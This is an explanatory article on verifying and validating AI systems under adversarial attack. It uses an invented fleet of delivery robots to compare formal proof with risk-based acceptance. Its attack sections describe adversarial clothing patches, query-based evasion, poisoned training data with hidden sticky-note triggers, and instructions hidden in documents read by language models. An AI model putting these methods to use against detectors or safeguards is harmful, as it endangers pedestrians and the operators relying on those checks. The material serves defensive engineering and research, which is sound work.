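# Risk-based verification and validation of AI systems when an attack forces an urgent update

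## Verification, validation and the choice an attack forces

Risk-based verification and validation is a way to decide how much checking an AI system needs before release. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. Complete verification would require evidence, by proof or by test, for every input and condition in the stated scope, but a system that works in the open world can meet far too many to cover. So developers usually use risk-based acceptance. They estimate the chance and severity of harm, focus most of their testing on the worst hazards, and release the system once the estimated risk is no higher than a stated acceptance threshold. The risk that remains after all the safeguards and tests is called the residual risk. ISO/IEC (2025), a specification on testing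 AI systems published jointly by two international standards bodies, also uses a system's risks to determine which tests suit it.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail. Once attackers are exploiting a weakness in a system already in use, every hour spent testing the repair leaves the weakness open for another hour. The exposure window runs from the start of the attack until a working fix or restriction is in place. An urgent update is a change that the operator releases before finishing the normal test programme, because the delay itself causes harm.

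### What the two checks compare

In a draft on verification and validation analysis that went back to committee in October 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) define a specification as a "documented set of mandatory requirements for a system". Suppose the specification requires a camera system to detect adults on foot in daylight. A tester can show it thousands of such adults and find that it complies. If the system is then used outside a school, where half the people in view are children on scooters, it may well fail validation even though it passed verification.

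The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from validation by who needs each check. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a software provider seeks to verify that its system meets the client's specification, while the client validates that the system meets its business needs. Only someone who knows the system's use and setting can validate it. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) define validation slightly differently, as establishing that the specification itself captures what the stakeholders want. Their definition is useful when an attack succeeds, because the fault may lie in the specification. For example, a detector that misses people in patterned coats may fully comply with a specification that doesn't mention such coats.

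Gaps of that sort are common. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, untestable or poorly defined. Even the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are unsettled. NIST was still inviting comments on how to define them when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

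Testing, mathematical proof, simulation and interviews with users can all provide evidence for verification or validation. NIST points out that a test result on an AI system stays valid for only a limited time, because the system's surroundings change and sometimes the system does too. Many results are also only probabilities.

Those probabilities depend on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions. The model would fail much more often in a northern city, where this weakness could affect most of January, than in a warm one, where it might never come up.

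### How a learned model differs from hand-written software

In hand-written software, a programmer decides what the program does and writes the code line by line. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes older AI written this way as "just software" for the tester, and the standard methods apply.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes how the developer chooses an untrained network, a data set, a training algorithm and a required level of performance, then runs the training until the network reaches that level. Nobody writes the rule for recognising a person, which is only implied by the examples. This complicates verification because, as Kroll and Berzins observe, a tester without an explicit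 specification has nothing definite to verify against. The developer can still set a target, such as a maximum miss rate, but it does not determine which people the model will miss.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which are adjusted during training. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and they generally have no clear meaning in terms of the task. Every image passes through the same network, and retraining can change many weights at once, so an update meant to help with one kind of image can alter the output for any other.

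In software testing, a regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Regression testing means retesting a system after a change to find such cases. Hand-written programs have regressions too, but a programmer who edits one function can usually trace which other parts of the program call it. Developers have no comparable way to trace the effects of a change to a learned model.

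Testers also cannot easily guess which inputs will cause trouble. Aircraft testers know from physics, before the first flight, that an aircraft behaves smoothly at most speeds and abruptly near the speed of sound. With many machine-learning methods, according to the Department of Defense, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and these trouble spots are scattered across the range of inputs instead of lying at its edges. In most cases no theory predicts where they are.

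### Three routes of attack

Attackers can work through a system's inputs, its training data or the software around it.

An input attack changes the data a model receives but not the model itself. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and have put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign classifier. The attacker does not need a copy of the model, because recent methods can find a working input from the model's answers to queries, typically fewer than 1,000 of them. For language models, input attacks include instructions that a user types or that somebody hides in a document the model will process.

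Much of this evidence comes from research settings, and attackers elsewhere can use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

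In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model that interprets a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The model still classifies ordinary stop signs and the usual test pictures correctly, so it could pass a normal test programme. The National Academies add that an attacker can poison the data for later retraining as well as for the initial training, which matters here because retraining is also a common repair.

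The software route covers all conventional attacks, including those on servers, networks and third-party code libraries. The National Academies' committee judged that these traditional threats often outweigh those specific to AI. This is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, but it is a reason not to assume that every attack on an AI system calls for a new model.

### What an update can be

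People use the word "update" for changes that differ a good deal in how much they disturb:

- Retrained weights. The developer adds examples of the attack, with the correct answers, to the training data and trains the model on them. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the more resilient defences against evasion, but it usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Any output may change.
- An added filter. A separate component screens inputs before they reach the model, or outputs after they leave it. The weights stay as they were, so the model's handling of whatever the filter lets through untouched stays the same too. The new danger is that the filter blocks or distorts something harmless.
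- A changed instruction or rule. For a language model this may be the standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, and rewording it can affect any answer. For a robot it may be a lower speed limit, which alters how the machine moves and leaves its vision model alone.
- A software patch. Programmers correct ordinary code, for instance a library through which the intruder got in. Patches look like the most contained of these changes, and often are, but the National Academies note that even an update to sensor software can shift the data a model receives. The model is then the same and its inputs are not.

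ISO/IEC say in their draft that software updates, improved algorithms and new data can all affect the conditions under which people carry out or repeat the checks. One dispute is over how much of the checking to repeat.

### An invented example: 1,000 delivery robots

In this invented example, a firm runs 1,000 delivery robots that rely on a vision model to detect pedestrians. The firm accepts a model only if it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. Somebody publishes a pattern online that, when printed and worn, causes the model to miss the wearer. The firm's engineers have a retrained model ready in 6 hours, but the full test programme takes 10 days. It covers eight conditions, one after another, with 30 hours of simulation for each and 1,000 encounters an hour. That comes to 30,000 simulated encounters per condition and 240,000 in total.

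The pattern is realistic. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes how researchers first added a patch to each person in a set of pictures so that a detector failed to locate the people, and then printed such patches on T-shirts. Later designs tiled the pattern over the whole garment so that it worked from every side, and one group made adversarial camouflage clothing that looked natural. It is less certain that a pattern downloaded from the internet would defeat a particular firm's model, although attacks made against one model often work against others.

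Publishing the pattern changes the operational profile, even though the model's weights stay the same. While practically nobody wore the pattern, the model could meet its threshold even if it missed everyone who did. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 now wears it and the model misses every one of them, those misses alone use up the firm's whole allowance, before any ordinary misses are counted. A miss rate is an average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, using a planned sample of conditions for the average and a red team for the worst case. A red team consists of testers who play the attacker and use each result to guide the next attempt.

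The firm has four options:

- Finish the full programme. The old model stays in service while the retrained one goes through all eight conditions, and the exposure window lasts 10 days and 6 hours. Even this would fall short of complete verification, since 240,000 encounters are still a sample.
- Release at a stated risk after partial tests. The firm runs the parts of the programme that cover the worst hazards, writes down the residual risk it is accepting, and releases the retrained model some time between hour 6 and day 10.
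- Release now and watch. The retrained model goes out after 6 hours. The firm might use a staged rollout, sending it to a few robots first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong, and a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use and raises an alarm or intervenes. It can also roll back to the earlier version, though here the earlier version is the one with the known weakness. If the new model does not in fact stop the attack, releasing it does not close the exposure window.
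- Park the robots. The firm halts the fleet until the tests are finished, or switches it to a fallback mode, a more limited way of operating that does not depend on the vision model. Halting the robots ends the exposure at once and ends the deliveries too.

Each option has serious supporters. They part company over five questions:

- How much of a system like this can anyone verify completely, by proof or by exhaustive test?
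- Can a test programme of practical length show that the model meets a threshold such as 1 miss in 10,000?
- The firm tested the old model thoroughly before it went into service. How much of that evidence still holds for a model with different weights?
- When does waiting cost more than releasing a fix that has had too little testing?
- Who may accept the risk on behalf of the firm, and of the pedestrians, when there are hours to decide and not weeks?

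## The case for complete verification, and where it stops being possible

Even if the robot firm finished its ten-day programme, it would have tested only a sample of what its robots may meet. People who favour proof see this as the basic weakness of testing against an attacker, because a test shows only how a model behaves on the cases somebody tried, and the attacker looks for the others. A proof uses the model's weights to reach a conclusion about every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would have thought of. If the range includes every pattern that fits on a shirt, the firm no longer has to guess what the next pattern will look like.

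In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this argument for AI systems in general. A red team that finds no serious failure may have missed one. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. An adversary may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and passed tests cannot rule that out.

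They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but AI systems face attackers who look for weak points, while bridges are built to withstand wind and traffic. Bridge engineers also design for assumed loads, with safety margins, rather than trying to prove that a bridge can never collapse.

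Part of the argument is pure logic. One working exploit is enough to establish that a program has an exploit. The statement that it has none is about every possible input, so a list of passed tests does not settle it unless the list is exhaustive. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, build their case on this difference. (Π1 is the logicians' label for a claim about every case, and Σ1 for a claim that some case exists.)

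### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the robots, it might include how fast they brake on wet paving and how people step off a kerb. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the annual chance of a robot hitting someone to stay below a set figure. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

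Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a certificate an absolute proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation or, where nobody can find a proof, an estimate that converges with more computing time. This makes the approach closer to risk-based acceptance than its name suggests, because somebody still has to decide what probability of a violation is acceptable.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. One method it describes is to distil part of what a model has learned into ordinary code that people can formally verify. To show the method's limits, it gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. Detecting pedestrians is more like recognising a face than steering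 a rocket, so the method is less likely to work for it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on these lines, due to end in 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann reports two changes of direction. Because AI progressed faster than expected, the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools that AI agents use to write and check proofs. It had also hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". That now looks less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Much of what it hopes to verify is AI output, such as code, chip designs and control systems, although some of those systems contain neural networks.

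*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends guaranteed safe AI to agents that act through software tools. Before a requested operation runs, a checker requires a proof that the operation respects a contract. For example, an agent that handles payments might have to prove that a transfer stays under a limit. This approach has the advantage of not requiring a model of the agent's internal reasoning. But the formal description must cover every relevant change that happens while the operation runs, including changes from outside, so the method depends on restricting access to the protected system.

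### How a proof about a neural network works

A verifier for neural networks works from the weights. Many networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is "on", or zero if it is not. Once the verifier has determined which units are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which is easy to bound. Verification is hard because a unit may be on for some inputs in the range being checked and off for others.

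An example network has two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The first unit receives 2·x1 − x2. Its lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the unit is always on. The second unit receives x1 − 2·x2, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so it can be on or off, and an exact proof has to cover both cases.

Suppose the network's output is the first unit minus the second, and the claim is that the output always stays above 0.45. The quickest method uses only the two units' ranges. The first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.4, so the output is at least 0.1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the first unit reaches its lowest value only when x1 = 0.4 and the second reaches its highest only when x1 = 0.6, so the two can't occur together.

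A better method keeps track of x1 and x2 and replaces the second unit with a straight line that never falls below it. For inputs between −0.2 and 0.4, that line is two-thirds of (x1 − 2·x2 + 0.2). The output is then at least (4/3)·x1 + (1/3)·x2 − 0.133, which is never less than 0.433. This bound is much closer but still not enough.

Splitting gives two cases. If the second unit is on, the output is (2·x1 − x2) − (x1 − 2·x2) = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.5. If it is off, the output is 2·x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.5. Both outputs are above 0.45, so the claim holds for every pair of inputs in the range.

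An incomplete verifier stops at bounds like the first two and may return "unknown" for a claim that is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. "Complete" here means only that the tool can settle any claim it is given, which is far from complete verification of the system.

With n undecided units there can be 2^n cases. Ten units give 1,024, and 300 give a number with 91 digits. In practice verifiers compute bounds after each split and drop every branch where the bounds already prove the claim, so they seldom visit all the cases, but no known method guarantees this. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is therefore quick to check, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out can take exponential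 time in the worst case.

The networks of that period were small. Researchers worked on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units and five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and tools still improved for nearly a decade on the cases people cared about.

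### How far the tools reach in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately simple entrant, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 1,551.

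The table shows how the winning tool did on seven of the sets, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
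| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5–3.8 million weights | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, under 80,000 weights | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million weights | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone no longer determines whether verification succeeds. The tool proved all 18 claims about a network with 138 million weights, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use arithmetic that is harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs confirmation because no other tool came close to it. A false "proved" would also be hard to catch, because the designers of the problem set had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

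The traffic-sign row shows that a proof cannot make a vulnerable model safe when it comes under attack. If the claim being verified is false, a verifier can at best find a counterexample, which engineers can then use as training data.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a counterexample, and the winner's single error came on a set designed to expose such mistakes. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so a claim that holds by a narrow margin in the proof may fail when the network runs. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

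### Too many inputs to try

A small colour image, 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. No test programme will ever cover a noticeable fraction of them.

In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense concluded that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It cites unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, the complexity and opacity of some models, their many parameters and their complicated dependence on the training data. It adds that developers change these systems so quickly that results from one round of tests are hard to generalise. It does not list the number of possible inputs as a reason. The guidebook recommends formal methods, a family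 of mathematical techniques that includes these proofs, as a complement to physical testing.

Supporters of proof can answer that a proof never lists every possible image. The verifier needs only a description of the region to be checked, such as "this photograph, with each value free to move by one step", which is short even when the region contains a vast number of images. Each image given to the VGG-16 network in the competition has 150,528 values, and some of the claims let all of them vary at once.

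Complete verification is harder for language. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query a model would have to try them all in the worst case. Verification becomes practical when the permitted texts follow a compact formal rule, which free-form user input of up to 2,000 words does not.

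Verifiers can so far handle only parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds for the first attention layer of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and extends the method to the second. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error of the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret such layers, and say that the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Even if a verifier could handle the whole model, many of the claims one would like to prove about it would be false.

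Combinatorial testing offers testers a partial answer. NIST gives the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. If failures come from at most three switches acting together, testers only need to cover every combination of settings for every three switches. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight settings for each choice, which makes 47,872 combinations. Each test covers 5,984 of them, and 33 well-chosen tests cover them all.

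The robot firm could describe a street with switches of this kind: rain or dry, dark or light, parked cars or none. A short test programme would then cover every three-way combination, including some that the firm may well miss with its present plan of testing one condition after another. But the method can only combine factors that somebody has listed. Nobody had listed "wearing the pattern" before the pattern appeared online, and the pattern itself works through thousands of pixel values together rather than three.

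### No written definition of a pedestrian

To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, somebody would have to define which images contain one, using a condition on the 150,528 numbers that make up an image. Nobody knows how to write that condition, which is why the firm trained a network. "Harmful answer" is no easier to define. This problem doesn't arise for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so a rule about a distant aircraft is a condition on those inputs.

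Most of the image problems in VNN-COMP use a picture labelled by a person instead of a definition of an object such as a stop sign. The designers ask whether the network keeps the right label for every slightly altered version of the picture, so they only have to define "slightly". A proof for one picture of a stop sign does not cover other stop signs.

One of the competition's problem sets applies the idea to two small language classifiers, one for users who ask a chatbot whether it is human and one for medical questions. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, turned each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The tools then had to prove or disprove that the classifier gives the same, correct answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and disproved the claim in 662. Some of those failures may not matter,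 because a point in the box need not correspond to a real sentence. A proof also doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box.

Another approach is to specify what the system may do rather than what it must perceive. Kroll and Berzins suggest setting bounds on its behaviour and proving that anything it does within them is safe, whatever the model has learned. The robot firm could require that a robot slow to a crawl whenever its laser rangefinder detects anything within three metres. That rule is easy to write and needs no definition of a pedestrian. This approach seems the best answer to the missing specification, though the robot's rule protects people only as well as the rangefinder works. Kroll and Berzins also warn that the assumptions behind such safety claims are hard to validate.

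*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that a certificate shows only that an action satisfied the rule as encoded, so the written rule still needs validation. Ammann expects this validation to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. If machines do the proving, most of what people still have to trust will be the specifications and the assumptions around them.

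### A world that no model contains

A proof about braking distance depends on a model of the road. Dalrymple and colleagues say this world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the safety specification, and should err on the side of caution where it can. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that developers turn to learned components because the environment is open and changing, as in city driving. A world model is therefore hardest to write where developers most want machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees for such systems, and propose aiming for provable statistical guarantees.

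An open world also undermines tests. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without human intervention. That record may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A test result depends on conditions that the testers may never have written down, whereas a proof has to state its assumptions. If the proof for the robots assumes that nobody approaches at more than three metres a second, the firm can see children on scooters along its routes and know that the proof does not cover them. Ammann's programme includes plans for monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs.

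This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions. Engineers can also restrict where the robots operate, for instance by keeping them inside a fenced depot. Neither step helps much on a public pavement, where the attacker can also read the list of assumptions and choose which one to break.

### Triggers that nobody knows to look for

Some poisoned models behave normally until they meet a trigger, such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign. The National Academies judged it "intractable to test against all possible triggers" and noted that attackers can hide triggers from people and machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the trigger is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not already know it.

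Proof ought to have its greatest advantage here, because it covers every trigger within its range, known or unknown. But a typical proof covers only small changes to each pixel, and a sticky note changes a few pixels completely. To rule out sticky notes, the verifier would have to allow any colours in any patch of a given size, anywhere on the sign. That would leave far more units undecided, and so far more cases to split.

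The National Academies recommend making such attacks hard to carry out, mainly by denying outsiders access to the training data. Against attacks that aim to degrade overall performance, they recommend monitors that check the model in use. Testers would plant their own backdoor and check whether the monitor detects it. This is a sensible test, but a trigger that works on one sign in one street would barely affect overall performance.

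### Proofs about very small changes

For the vision transformers in VNN-COMP, the claims allow each colour value to change by one step out of 255. Another set of claims concerns an indoor robot's camera, and the winning tool settled 99 of the 100 problems in that set. The set's designers give a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the ranges covered. A delivery robot at walking pace moves that far in about ten millionths of a second.

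Developers can train a network to make wider claims easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0% safe from changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in pixel values. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%, and few firms would deploy a street detector that is wrong about four pictures in ten.

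Complete verification can also be slow. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran for the full limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer, using nearly 35 days of machine time. A firm could finish sooner by renting more machines and running checks in parallel, but it would still have no answer for those pictures. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so the firm may have to repeat the checks when it retrains.

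Researchers have several ways to widen the range of inputs a proof covers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), for example, aims at global robustness, which concerns the network's whole input space rather than the surroundings of chosen pictures. Other researchers put an image generator in front of the network. In one VNN-COMP set, five numbers control a generated picture of the road, one for the distance to the car ahead and four for the surroundings. A proof over a range of those numbers covers realistic changes, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. These proofs apply only to pictures the generator can produce, which are unlikely to include an attacker's shirt.

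Proofs that cover a whole operating range already exist for systems with few inputs. The control tasks in the table have two to six inputs, and the claims about them apply to every state within the stated limits. Such a proof may be within reach for the part of a robot that sets how hard it brakes, even though it is not within reach for the part that processes vision.

### Whether AI-written proofs change this

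In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. A reader needs to trust only the checker and the statement it checked, not the AI that found the proof. This raises the question of whether the same method could now verify neural networks.

The prospects for complete verification are good for ordinary code, because programmers can often state what a function must do and the code has a structure that a proof can follow. *ConVer* (2026) describes a method in which language models write contracts, the conditions that each part of a program requires and guarantees, and a conventional verifier checks them. At best, the method verified 7 programs in one set of 11 difficult ones. The other four, which failed with every model, needed conditions that span several procedures.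 The models tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026, so the result probably understates what is possible now.

AI also helps verify neural networks. It can write the verifiers. Two researchers built vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. AI can also search for certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find and much easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling as a system settles into a stable state. In the competition, the two leading tools settled all 80 claims of this kind about a network that controls a simplified quadcopter.

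Kang and Kim argue that better provers do not remove the basic limit. They prove that an undecidable question remains undecidable even if an AI proposes candidates for a program to check, however good the proposals are. Their theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but for one fixed ReLU network and a bounded range of inputs, the question is decidable, and a complete verifier will eventually answer it. The difficulty there is the length of the proof. Because the problem is NP-complete, most computer scientists expect that some true claims about such networks have no short proof, in which case no AI could find one.

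For the robots, though, the missing specification is the more immediate obstacle. Nobody has a formal statement that means "this model detects everyone on the pavement", so a prover has nothing to prove. If the firm's urgent update is a software patch or a lower speed limit, it may soon be reasonable to demand a machine-checked proof before release. For a retrained vision model, the firm can get proofs about small changes to chosen pictures but must rely on tests for the rest.

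## The case for accepting a stated level of risk, and how the level is chosen

The robot firm can prove little about its retrained vision model, so some chance of a robot hitting a pedestrian will remain however long the firm tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) likewise accepts that nobody can show a US defence system to be entirely free of risk. It proposes judging a system by whether its known residual risks, and the gaps in people's understanding of it, fit the operational need, the policy and the tolerance for risk.

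Supporters of risk-based acceptance add that a firm under attack accepts some risk whatever it does. It can keep the old model, with its weakness, for ten days while it waits for test results, or release the new model after six hours and risk regressions that nobody has looked for. Once the firm has written estimates of both risks, people can compare them with each other and with the good that the robots do.

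The comparison should include the benefit, as the example of electricity shows. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, each person's risk of dying from electricity is about 1 in a million a year. Electricity also saves many more lives than it takes, by heating and lighting homes and running life-support machines, so a rule against any product that can kill would have led to more deaths.

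Testing time is also limited. If the firm treats every failure as equally important, tests for misdelivered parcels will take up hours it could have spent testing how the system responds to children crossing the road at dusk.

### From a list of hazards to a test plan

Engineers worked this way long before machine learning. US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the 2012 standard for system safety in US military projects, describes a process with eight elements. Applied to the robots, its main steps are these:

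1. List the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to death, injury or damage. The vision model may miss a pedestrian, a robot may stop across a wheelchair ramp, and a battery may catch fire. Kapusta and colleagues warn that specialists working separately leave holes in such lists. A security team may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks only the mechanical parts, so neither considers a printed patch that makes a robot move unsafely.
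2. Rate each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.
3. Set a threshold for the risk that the firm will accept.
4. Reduce the risks above the threshold, and assign test effort to match. Instead of dividing its 240 hours equally among the eight conditions, the firm might spend 100 on rain after dark, where a miss is most likely, and 10 on dry daylight.
5. Record the residual risk. Under the military standard, a tracking system holds the original risk of each hazard, the target, the measures taken, the evidence that they worked and the formal acceptance of whatever remains. Who may give that acceptance in a hurry is a separate dispute.

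The third step is the hardest because the firm needs a threshold for the model as well as one for the whole robot.

### Where 1 miss in 10,000 comes from

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the developer of a learned model should set a target for the likelihood of each harm, whereas analysts in ordinary engineering usually estimate the likelihood of a failure. These targets become the minimum performance that the model must reach.

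Suppose the firm will accept 1 serious injury in 10 million trips. It can work back from there to the vision model:

- If 1% of contacts between a robot and a person cause a serious injury, the robots may make at most 1 contact in 100,000 trips.
- Each robot has a brake that works independently of the vision model. If the brake fails to prevent contact after 1% of misses, the model may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 trips.
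- If a robot meets 10 pedestrians on a trip, the model may miss at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

The same sum run forwards is

1/10,000 × 10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

If each of the 1,000 robots makes 20 trips a day, the fleet meets 200,000 pedestrians daily. A model exactly at its threshold would miss 20 of them. The robots would touch somebody about once every five days and seriously injure somebody about once every 500 days.

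The 1% must be the brake's failure rate after a miss, which may be higher than its overall failure rate because conditions such as heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a laser rangefinder at the same time. If the brake fails after 10% of misses, the fleet causes 1 serious injury in a million trips, ten times the limit, even though the vision model still meets its own threshold.

### Which factor the attack breaks

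For somebody wearing the printed pattern, the first factor, the chance of a miss, rises from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1. If the brake relies on a laser, it still works, and the wearer's chance of a serious injury in one encounter rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000.

The effect on the fleet depends on how many pedestrians wear the pattern. If 1 in 10,000 does, the miss rate doubles and the firm can expect a serious injury every 250 days instead of every 500. If 1 in 100 does, the firm can expect one about every five days.

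A brake that used the same camera and model would fail when they did, so the wearer's risk would be 1 in 100 per encounter. Even a laser brake may do worse under attack than it did in tests, because the people in the tests were not trying to beat it, as an attacker can by stepping out from behind a parked van.

Nessler and colleagues base their method on random samples from a precisely defined area of use, and treat guards against attack as important but secondary. That priority makes sense for ordinary failures, but once the pattern is on sale, the old sample no longer represents the pedestrians on the street, and the firm needs a second threshold for wearers. If it expects at most 1 pedestrian in 100 to wear the pattern and allows the new model to miss 1 wearer in 200, missed wearers will make up at most 1 in 20,000 pedestrians. That is half of the firm's overall allowance of 1 in 10,000,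 which leaves the other half for pedestrians who aren't wearing the pattern.

So far we have assumed the limit of 1 serious injury in 10 million trips. There are four common ways to justify such a figure.

### Comparison with current practice

People already accept some harm from the activity that a new system replaces, so one option is to require the system to cause no more harm than that activity does. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, calling for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

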